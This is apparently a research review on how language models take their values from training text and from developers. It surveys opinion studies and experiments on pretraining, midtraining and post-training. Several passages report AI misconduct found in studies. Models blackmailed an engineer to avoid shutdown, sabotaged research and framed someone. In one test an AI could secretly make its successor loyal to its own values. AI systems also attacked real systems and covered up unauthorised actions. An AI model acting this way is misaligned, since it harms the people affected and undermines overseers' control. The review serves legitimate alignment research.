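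Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to Russian opinion than to American opinion. Asking the model how a Russian would answer did, but it sometimes produced a caricature of Russian opinion. For example, when asked this way, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians choose.

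Researchers have since surveyed many Chinese and European models, and more researchers now test several wordings of each question. They can also examine the training text of open models.

### Which countries newer models resemble

Models still tend to give Western answers, wherever their developers are based. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires. One covered moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and the other asked whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second, the Chinese models leaned a little less towards American answers than the American models did, but this difference was only a tenth the size of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese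 changed little.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. Ten of their twelve models answered enough questions to be placed. All ten, including four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expression half.

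The country or region that models most resemble depends on the test. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among answers that each suited a different group of cultures. On average, they picked the answers for Nordic and Germanic cultures more often than those for English-speaking cultures. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted people into five types by their values and found that models were nearest to a type most common in South America and Eastern Europe. But that type has the most extreme values of the five, so models may be nearest to it because their answers are extreme.

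Ignorance of other countries doesn't fully explain why models default to Western opinions. For *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, to estimate how people in 40 named countries would answer survey questions. The estimates were generally close to each country's most recent survey results.

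There is less new evidence on age. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) still relies on the 2023 finding that models represent people over 65 poorly, and notes that the 2023 study did not prompt models to answer as people of a given age.

### Politics, language and the developer's home

Most models lean left on political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this for six models on three tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role play instead and found the same lean in seven of eight models. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but its answers varied too much for the result to be statistically significant.

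The leftward lean is weaker on concrete decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight leading models gave left-leaning answers to a questionnaire, but when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most of them agreed most often with centre and centre-right parties. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of the referendums, so it may have been recalling results from its training text.

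Models from different countries can also have similar politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in the 2026 Swedish election. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral took fairly similar positions, although their developers are American, Chinese and French. The theory predicts this if the developers train their models on much the same text.

The developer's region matters more when the question is about countries or public figures. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe politically important people and found that the models' moral assessments of them varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), which used American political questions, found no significant link between the developer's region and a model's political orientation.

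The effect of language is also uneven. According to *We're Cooked!* (2026), earlier work found that GPT models give more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies, and traced this to the training data and the filtering. But Haslett and colleagues found that switching to Chinese made little difference to moral judgments. A language may affect the answer mainly when the text in that language contains distinctive views on the question.

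### Corpus or post-training?

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should show whether an opinion came from the corpus (the pretraining text) or from post-training.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. It was the only one of the seven post-trained models that clearly favoured China. In six of the seven families, though, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. A split at least that uneven would occur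 by chance one time in eight, but a test that also counted the size of the changes gave stronger evidence.

Left-right opinions seem to start earlier, in pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English text used to train three open model families and used other language models to label its political leaning. The pretraining collections contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and two sets of post-training data contained 4.5 and 6.3. The base version of one model, OLMo 3, already took the same sides as its post-trained versions on issues such as welfare and migration.

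Across eight issues, the stances in the training text and those of the model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence that the text shaped the model than it seems, because the stances in the different pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would therefore probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results don't establish cause, though experiments that change the text can do so.

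*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also found a liberal lean in a base model, which gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of political questions. This may not conflict with davinci's equal scores for liberals and conservatives, because the two studies measured different things. A model that spreads its probability widely can score well with both groups even if its top answers lean one way.

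Post-training can then weaken or amplify the opinions a model learned from the corpus. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers rose after post-training, from 3% to 22% in a Gemma model, from 0% to 11% in a Llama model and from 5% to 16% in a Qwen model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when one group's opinions were in the majority in post-training data, the model favoured that group more strongly than the data did, at least on questions the data covered.

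Training on preferences can change which country's opinions a model most resembles. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared open models before and after such training. All the models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before it, and closer to Americans' afterwards. But Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

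All these comparisons depend on base models answering questions sensibly, but some don't. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Bladon and Bent concede that their base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. The best reading for now is that the liberal lean begins in the corpus and post-training adjusts its strength, while the preference for the developer's own country comes mostly from post-training.

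### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that small changes in presentation can alter the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options and switched between numbered and written replies. These changes often shifted the answers of the five models they tested by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendlier or more combative instruction could move a model on the cultural map by as much as the distance between countries. In 42% of their combinations of model and question, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the variation between models.

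One remedy is to average over many wordings. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using 72 versions of the prompt. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) also averages over paraphrases, then corrects for a model's tendency to favour particular answer words. Another remedy is to ask the model to estimate the distribution of answers in a population, as Daryani and colleagues did. They cite a study in which the distributions from original and reworded prompts correlated above 0.96. This method gives steadier estimates, but it measures what a model predicts about people rather than which answer it would give itself.

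Nguyen and Ahmad found the broad Western lean despite the noise, so it passes these checks, but a claim that one model is more Swedish than another usually won't.

Forced choices can also create apparent preferences. An earlier study had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues allowed the models to be indifferent, the study's main findings did not replicate. Bladon and Bent tried to avoid this problem by also asking which country had acted *less* justifiably. If a preference is real, the answer should reverse, and they based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where it reliably reversed. A looser standard kept 75 scenarios and gave results in the same direction.

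Free writing avoids the problem. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote texts on disputed issues. Their positions were still closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

A model may also adjust its answers to suit the person asking. In the audit of six models, answers moved to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and they moved furthest in the models that leaned furthest left by default. A stance that changes with the audience does not meet our definition of a value, even if the default answer is consistent.

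Opinions may not predict conduct, and this objection is the hardest to answer. The Swiss votes differed from the questionnaire, and they were still only answers. Khan and colleagues tested something closer to conduct by having models compare job applicants' cover letters, which the team had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences again depended heavily on how the researchers posed the task. These results are therefore evidence of opinions rather than values.

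### An uneven elder

A corpus gives more weight to people who write more, unlike a poll, which counts each person once. Someone who posts online every day for ten years contributes thousands of passages, while someone who never posts contributes none. According to *Synthetic social data* (2025), web text may over-represent English speakers, Westerners and city dwellers, and under-represent people who are poor, rural or offline. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly could therefore still represent the public's opinions poorly.

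People with different politics also write about different subjects. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. This might explain why, in a study by Santurkar and colleagues, even models with liberal views on most topics sided with conservatives on religion. If so, a model's opinions on each topic come from the people who write about it most, and its opinions taken together may not match those of any real person.

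Developers then filter the text, but this seems to affect the strength of its political stances more than their direction. In the collections Ceron and colleagues examined, the less filtered text leaned the same way as the more filtered text. The clearest differences were in how strongly the text favoured an open foreign policy and opposed free-market economics.

Developers also give some text more weight than the rest. A tenth of OLMo 3's pretraining was on a filtered collection less than a twentieth the size of the main one. Opinions in that smaller collection therefore had more influence than their share of the text suggests.

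Old text also stays in the corpus. When Daryani and colleagues compared models' estimates with two decades of surveys, the estimates for a country tended to lag several years behind its latest results. The models also rarely reproduced reversals in social trends. If a country has recently become more religious, a model may therefore still describe it as secular, because most writing about it predates the change.

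## Does changing the training text change a model's values, and does the change last?

Surveys can show that a model's opinions resemble those in its training text, but only an experiment can show that the text produced them. Researchers train models on texts that differ in one part, then compare how the models behave. Most of the recent experiments change what the text says about AI, and so about the model being trained.

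### Text about the learner

A language model's training text contains many descriptions of how AI behaves, from technical papers about deception to science fiction about murderous computers. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant. If the model bases its own conduct on these descriptions, warnings that AI will misbehave could make it more likely to misbehave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

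*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a last stage of pretraining called midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text. A second trained on text filtered to remove most writing about AI, which made up about 9% of the total. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

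Each test question offered a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
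|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, minus most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence because the documents did not cover its questions. For each question in the other column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI in similar situations and as many about badly behaved AI, which is close to coaching a student for an exam. On the questions not covered, documents about well-behaved AI still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while documents about badly behaved AI made no difference.

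The case for self-fulfilling alignment is therefore stronger than the case for self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect indifference as much as bad intentions. The filter's benefit is also hard to interpret, because the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as hostile writing.

Other AI models wrote the added documents at the researchers' request, so under our definitions those models are parents. But the documents imitate news articles, textbooks and fiction, and the new model learns from them just as it learns from human text, so they are a fair test of how such text can affect a model's values.

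The good examples also had far more influence than their share of the corpus would suggest. The filter flagged about 46 billion tokens of the ordinary pretraining text, and the researchers added only 5 billion tokens of good examples at that stage. Yet this smaller set, which dealt directly with an AI's choices, outweighed a much larger amount of loosely related writing. Our equation for learning from a library doesn't capture this, because we assumed that a model takes up a trait in proportion to the passages that show it.

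### Advice, stories and rehearsals

Anthropic has tried similar methods on its commercial models. In 2025, the company reported that in an invented scenario, models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted largely of chats without tool use. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it behaved the way its pretraining text suggested an AI would.

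The effect of the AI's name is some evidence for this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. So safety training had changed the character called Claude without fully changing how the model expected an AI to act.

The researchers then compared several sets of training examples. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each one, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

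| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of examples barely helped, although every answer in it was correct. Those answers tended not to mention the temptation, while the better ones explained why giving in would be wrong. Training on examples in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much text in which the AI faced the temptation itself, even though the AI took no action in the advice examples.

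Training on cases like the test also carried over less well to other situations. On a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on either amount of test-like cases. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations unlike its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Training on test-like cases had fixed the tested behaviour but left much of the underlying problem, and had made the test less useful as a warning.

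The quality of the advice mattered. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%. Because the answers were rewritten to fit the constitution, the values in these examples came from people by way of an earlier model.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. They narrated the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this attention to psychological health matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical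 AI would have the same effect.

Making the training text more varied also helped. The researchers took safety exercises in which a user asks for something harmful, made the background instructions more varied, and added descriptions of tools the model did not need. Training on these versions reduced misconduct faster than training on the originals, even though the users' requests were the same.

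Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

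Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues highlight the methods that worked best, which they tested mainly on two older models in a few invented scenarios. They also found a sign of the problem Lindsey describes. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Training a model on good reasons for a value seems to make the value generalize to more situations than training on good examples does, though not to every situation the model will meet.

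### Which stage decides?

Post-training usually starts with example answers, then moves on to preferences or reinforcement learning. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the example answers set a model's stances, and training on the usual preference data then changed them little. Even when the preferred and rejected answers differed in values, a method called SimPO changed the stances only modestly, because it largely stops adjusting the model once the model favours the preferred answer by a set margin.

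Google DeepMind's interpretability team found much the same in two commercial models in 2026. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on example answers, and compared them with the released versions. Both versions of each model behaved very similarly in alignment dilemmas, refusing requests, cheating on a programming task and answering 50,000 real user prompts. The later stages of training evidently did little to change these behaviours. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

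In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering out the bad examples often works surprisingly poorly. The team examines three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after this stage and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in the invented scenario. If earlier models wrote the examples, hidden transmission could partly explain why filtering works poorly. Askin and colleagues' student models became misaligned even after a filter had removed every answer that looked misaligned.

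### What later training leaves in place

Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Most of the earlier difference between two of the models remained. The one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with stories of good AI.

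Two other results were odd. The model trained on stories of bad AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. The model trained on stories of good AI became slightly worse during post-training, perhaps because the safety examples dealt with users' harmful requests rather than with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

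None of this post-training deliberately contradicted the stories. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training examples do contradict them, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. A charter requires the clerk to choose among qualified crews by fairness criteria, such as which crew has had the fewest voyages that year. A clerk that cares only about profit would instead pick the cheapest crew.

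The researchers midtrained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then showed it 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so either motive could explain every choice. When the fair crew and the cheapest crew later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking clerks and then shown the same examples picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so midtraining had determined what the models learned from the examples.

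Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of picking the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The new examples were few, but they were the only ones that gave the model a reason to prefer one motive over the other, because the rest fitted both. A developer who checks millions of examples could easily overlook a few that teach the wrong motive.

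In conversation, the first model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before, so a survey would not have detected the change. Price also began to affect its conduct. Before the contrary examples, it followed the charter regardless of how much more the fair crew cost, but afterwards it did so less often as the price difference grew.

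Documents were also a weak way to teach rules that the later examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second invented setting, a new version of the programming language Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after training on examples than they had before it.

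Most of these experiments had one run per condition and used simple, artificial tasks. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the ones the team could copy from public descriptions.

### Reinforcement learning

The type of later training also matters. Using a smaller model, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous decision. With examples, midtraining on the charter had made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

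Baines and colleagues also cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear while models were learning to reason. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution and then with reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the documents lasted throughout that second stage.

But the reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so it provides little evidence about whether the documents' effects would last if training rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat by exploiting flawed rewards if its training encourages that.

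### Early or late?

A developer might try to instil a value earlier in training if later training can overwrite it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that new fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. Tice and colleagues cite the same work as finding that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

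Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the effect of timing directly. They inserted short first-person comments, totalling about 0.55% of the tokens, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote each comment, judging the preceding passage against a written constitution. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, others only in midtraining, and others never. All the models then had the same post-training, which used answers in a similar first-person style.

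Among models with 3 billion weights, the one given comments early in training ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while those given comments late or not at all ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with early comments also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. With 1.7 billion weights and a fifth as much text, the difference was only about 4 points, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early.

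Tice and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit from starting early. When they added their good stories only in the last 1% of base training, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they included them throughout. Adding them late also took only about a tenth as many stories.

The results may conflict because the two teams taught their models different things. The stories showed an AI making choices much like those in the test. The comments expressed principles, and the model had to apply them to dilemmas that its training never targeted. Late training may be enough for the first task but not the second. Chance could also have contributed, since pretraining is too expensive for either team to have repeated its main runs many times.

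Early training did not make values permanent. After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all of them followed the constitution less well and made riskier choices, though the models with early comments still did better than the rest. Refusals weakened more. About 2% of direct harmful requests succeeded before the chemistry training, compared with 20–60% afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

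The benefit of early comments also depended on post-training. The improvement on the dilemmas shrank when the researchers post-trained the model on ordinary answers instead of ones that matched the comments. Minder and colleagues explain this by personas, the characters a model learns to imitate from its corpus. In their account, pretraining adds a character with good values, and post-training has to make the assistant that character. But some of what the model learned in pretraining reached the assistant even without post-training examples of it. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early comments still cited such articles about 21% as often as it did with the full set of examples, while the model without comments never did.

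### A source that a whole generation shares

The theory predicts that changing a shared body of text will affect every learner that uses it, and these experiments make that plausible for AI. If people wrote differently about AI, this would affect every developer who trains on the web, even if none intended it. Developers can also speed up the change by generating billions of tokens of text that support the change they want and adding them to the next training run. Tice and colleagues have published their documents, so any developer could use them, and those who did would share any mistakes in them.

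The text about AI is also partly a record of earlier models. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so that the models could not know about it. Later models may well have met accounts of that test in their training, along with news reports of real misconduct. An older model's behaviour can therefore influence a newer one through what people write about it, even if no developer trains on the older model's outputs. (Transcripts of agents' own work are a more direct route.)

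How long a change lasts depends on what developers do next. Suppose a developer adds the good stories for one generation only, and this raises aligned choices from 60% to 94%, as happened on the questions that Tice and colleagues' documents did not cover. Suppose each later model then gets half of this disposition from its predecessor and half from ordinary text. The library equation gives 77%, about 69% and 64% for the next three models. If the developer instead pretrained the next model from scratch on ordinary text, without using the old one, the figure would return to 60% immediately. Keeping the stories in the corpus would hold it at 94%, unless post-training changed it.

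## What happens when one source shapes many models, or many sources shape one?

If many developers trained models on the documents that Tice and colleagues published, one source would shape many models. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman called this pattern one-to-many transmission. In many-to-one transmission, many sources shape one learner. Tamariz and colleagues summarise the usual view that one-to-many transmission can change a culture quickly, because each successive influential figure, such as a teacher or celebrity, influences a whole younger generation. Many-to-one transmission from a community whose members agree on religion or politics tends to make its young people alike and its traditions last.

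Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) tested this view mathematically in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*. They confirmed that many-to-one transmission can be extremely slow, but found that having a single teacher does not in itself speed up long-run change.

### One teacher in a group of 25

Their model is a group with a fixed number of members, *N*. At each step, one person is born and learns one of two variants of a trait, and then one of the others dies. *N* such steps make up a generation. To measure the long-run rate of change, *R*, Aoki and colleagues counted how many innovations per generation eventually replace the old variant throughout the group:

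*R* = *N* × *u* × *π*

Here *u* is the number of innovations each person makes per generation, and *π* is the chance that an innovation by one person takes over.

If newborns copy someone at random and neither variant has an advantage, *π* is 1/*N*, or 4% in a group of 25, about the size of a hunter-gatherer band. *N* then cancels out and *R* equals *u*, because a larger group produces more innovations but each is less likely to take over.

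Now suppose every newborn copies the same teacher until the teacher dies and a random survivor takes over the role. The teacher's own innovation takes over with probability (*N* + 1)/2*N*, or 0.52. This is because everyone else is as likely to die before the teacher as after, so by the time the teacher dies, about half the group has learned the innovation. An innovation by anyone else takes over with probability 1/2*N*, or 0.02, which is half its chance under random copying. If each person makes one innovation per generation, the expected number of takeovers per generation is

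0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1

This is the same as with random copying, because the teacher's gain equals everyone else's loss. Change speeds up only if the teacher innovates more than other people. If the teacher makes two innovations per generation, the total rises to 1.52. Aoki and colleagues leave open whether teachers innovate more. Teachers may know more and have more outside contacts, but other people may be more willing to experiment.

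The usual view probably arose partly because a successful innovation spreads quickly when there is a teacher. The table compares four ways of learning in a group of 25, with one innovation per person per generation.

| How newborns learn | Chance that an innovation takes over | Takeovers per generation | Generations a takeover lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random person | 4% | 1 | 24 |
| Copy the teacher | 52% if the teacher's, 2% if anyone else's | 1 | 4.1 if the teacher's, 5.1 if anyone else's |
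| Look at four people and follow the majority | 0.00001% | 0.000003 | 9.4 |
| Look at four people and adopt the new variant if any of them has it | 79% | 19.6 | 4.5 |

The third row shows conformist transmission, in which learners copy the majority with a small chance of error. An innovator starts out alone, so newborns almost never copy the innovation, and a takeover happens about once in 296,000 generations. The last row also has four sources per learner, yet change is faster there than under any other rule. The slowness therefore comes from following the majority rather than from having many sources. Aoki and colleagues chose extreme versions of each rule and advise using the figures only for comparison.

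They assumed that the new variant was neither better nor worse than the old one. Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, dropped that assumption. When people tended to give up new variants more readily than old ones, an innovation had a 2.9% chance of taking over in a group with a teacher and 2.4% in a group without one. When people tended to keep new variants more readily, the chances were 5.7% with a teacher and 22.5% without one. A teacher therefore makes unpopular innovations slightly more likely to spread and popular ones much less likely, because the outcome depends more on what the teacher happens to do.

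### One document, one base model or one teacher

The closest equivalent to such a teacher in AI is a document that governs every copy of a company's models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries.

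Only OpenAI can write the Model Spec, whereas anyone in the Aoki model could become the next teacher. A user who finds a better way for a model to comfort the bereaved can't make it standard unless OpenAI adopts it. The pace of change therefore depends on how much OpenAI revises the document, and one-to-many transmission can be conservative if the source changes little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

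A single edit can correct a mistaken rule for every future model, but any mistake it introduces would spread just as widely. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models what to do in hard cases, a weakness that could affect every model trained on them. Edits also take time to have an effect. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

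An open base model, whose weights anyone can download, spreads its values in much the same way but is harder to correct. If its developer finds a flaw and releases a new version, the copies already downloaded keep the flaw, and so do the models built from them. The developers of those models each have to repair or replace their own, and many may never hear of the problem.

Most public models descend from a few originals. A useful measure of this concentration is the effective population size, which is the size of a randomly copying population that would lose variety at the same rate. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that if only some individuals serve as role models, and each role model is equally likely to be copied, the effective size equals the number of role models, however many learners there are. In the Aoki model, where one teacher at a time serves the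 whole group, the effective size is about 2.26, and the group loses about 44% of its variety each generation.

If some role models are more popular than others, the effective size is 1 divided by the chance that two random learners have the same role model. Suppose developers build a million models from five base models, which account for 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of them. The chance that two random models share a base is 0.325, so the effective size is about three. A value found only in the least popular base would start in 5% of the million models, and could disappear if developers stopped building on that base.

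Models from different developers can also share a teacher without sharing weights, if they are trained on the same model's answers. Inherited flaws are hardest to correct in this case, because a developer may not know which model wrote the data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Google model and one from the company Writer both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but there may be an undisclosed one of some kind.

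### Many raters, authors or teachers

Hewlett and colleagues distinguish two ways a group can influence one person. In conformist transmission, the learner copies what is common. In concerted transmission, the group decides what the learner should do and its members all apply the same pressure, as when BaYaka women mimic and laugh at a man who boasts. Hewlett and colleagues consider concerted transmission conservative because it makes innovations hard to accept.

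Training on human ratings is closer to concerted transmission, since the model doesn't choose whom to copy, whereas agents that follow the majority at run time are closer to conformist transmission. What happens to a minority's values depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Suppose 30% of raters prefer a religious message of comfort to a secular one. If every rating counts separately, 30% of the training signal favours the religious message. If the developer instead uses the majority verdict of three random raters, the share falls to 22%, and with 25 raters to 2%. A model that always gives the answer it predicts most raters would prefer will never give the religious one.

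Adding raters makes the result a more reliable record of the majority's view but less informative about everyone else's. It also makes errors harder to correct if most raters share them. One careless rater has little effect on the model, but a developer who wants to reverse a common prejudice has to retrain, replace or overrule most of the raters.

An average can hide a large minority. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analysed people's choices about whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas. A tendency to protect the vulnerable accounted for 59% of the comparisons, and a tendency to protect high-status people for 26%. A single pooled ranking did not reveal the second tendency.

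Raters also can't choose an answer they aren't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. The researchers had written or edited some of the answers to express opposing values. They then gave the same requests to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers almost all expressed secular and self-expressive values, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

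Developers usually train models by asking raters to choose among a few answers sampled from models. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer that expressed traditional values. When researchers instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Training on sets written this way by one model taught minority preferences better than training on ordinary answers from 21 models.

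AI judges may not solve this problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and comparisons. Scores from language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well where the raters disagreed with each other.

A constitution drafted by the public would combine both structures, because many people would shape one document, which would then shape every copy of a model. If each principle needed a majority, a principle that 26% of people supported would be dropped before training. But a document can also include a rule for handling disagreement, such as asking about a user's beliefs before offering comfort. A majority vote between two answers can't express such a rule unless one of the answers follows it.

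### When many sources make the same mistake

A developer can also train one student on several teachers. If the student learns from the average of their outputs, a rare trait should survive in proportion to its frequency among the teachers, as Gilestro's model predicts. If the developer keeps only the answers that most of the teachers give, the trait is likely to vanish, as it does among Aoki's conformists.

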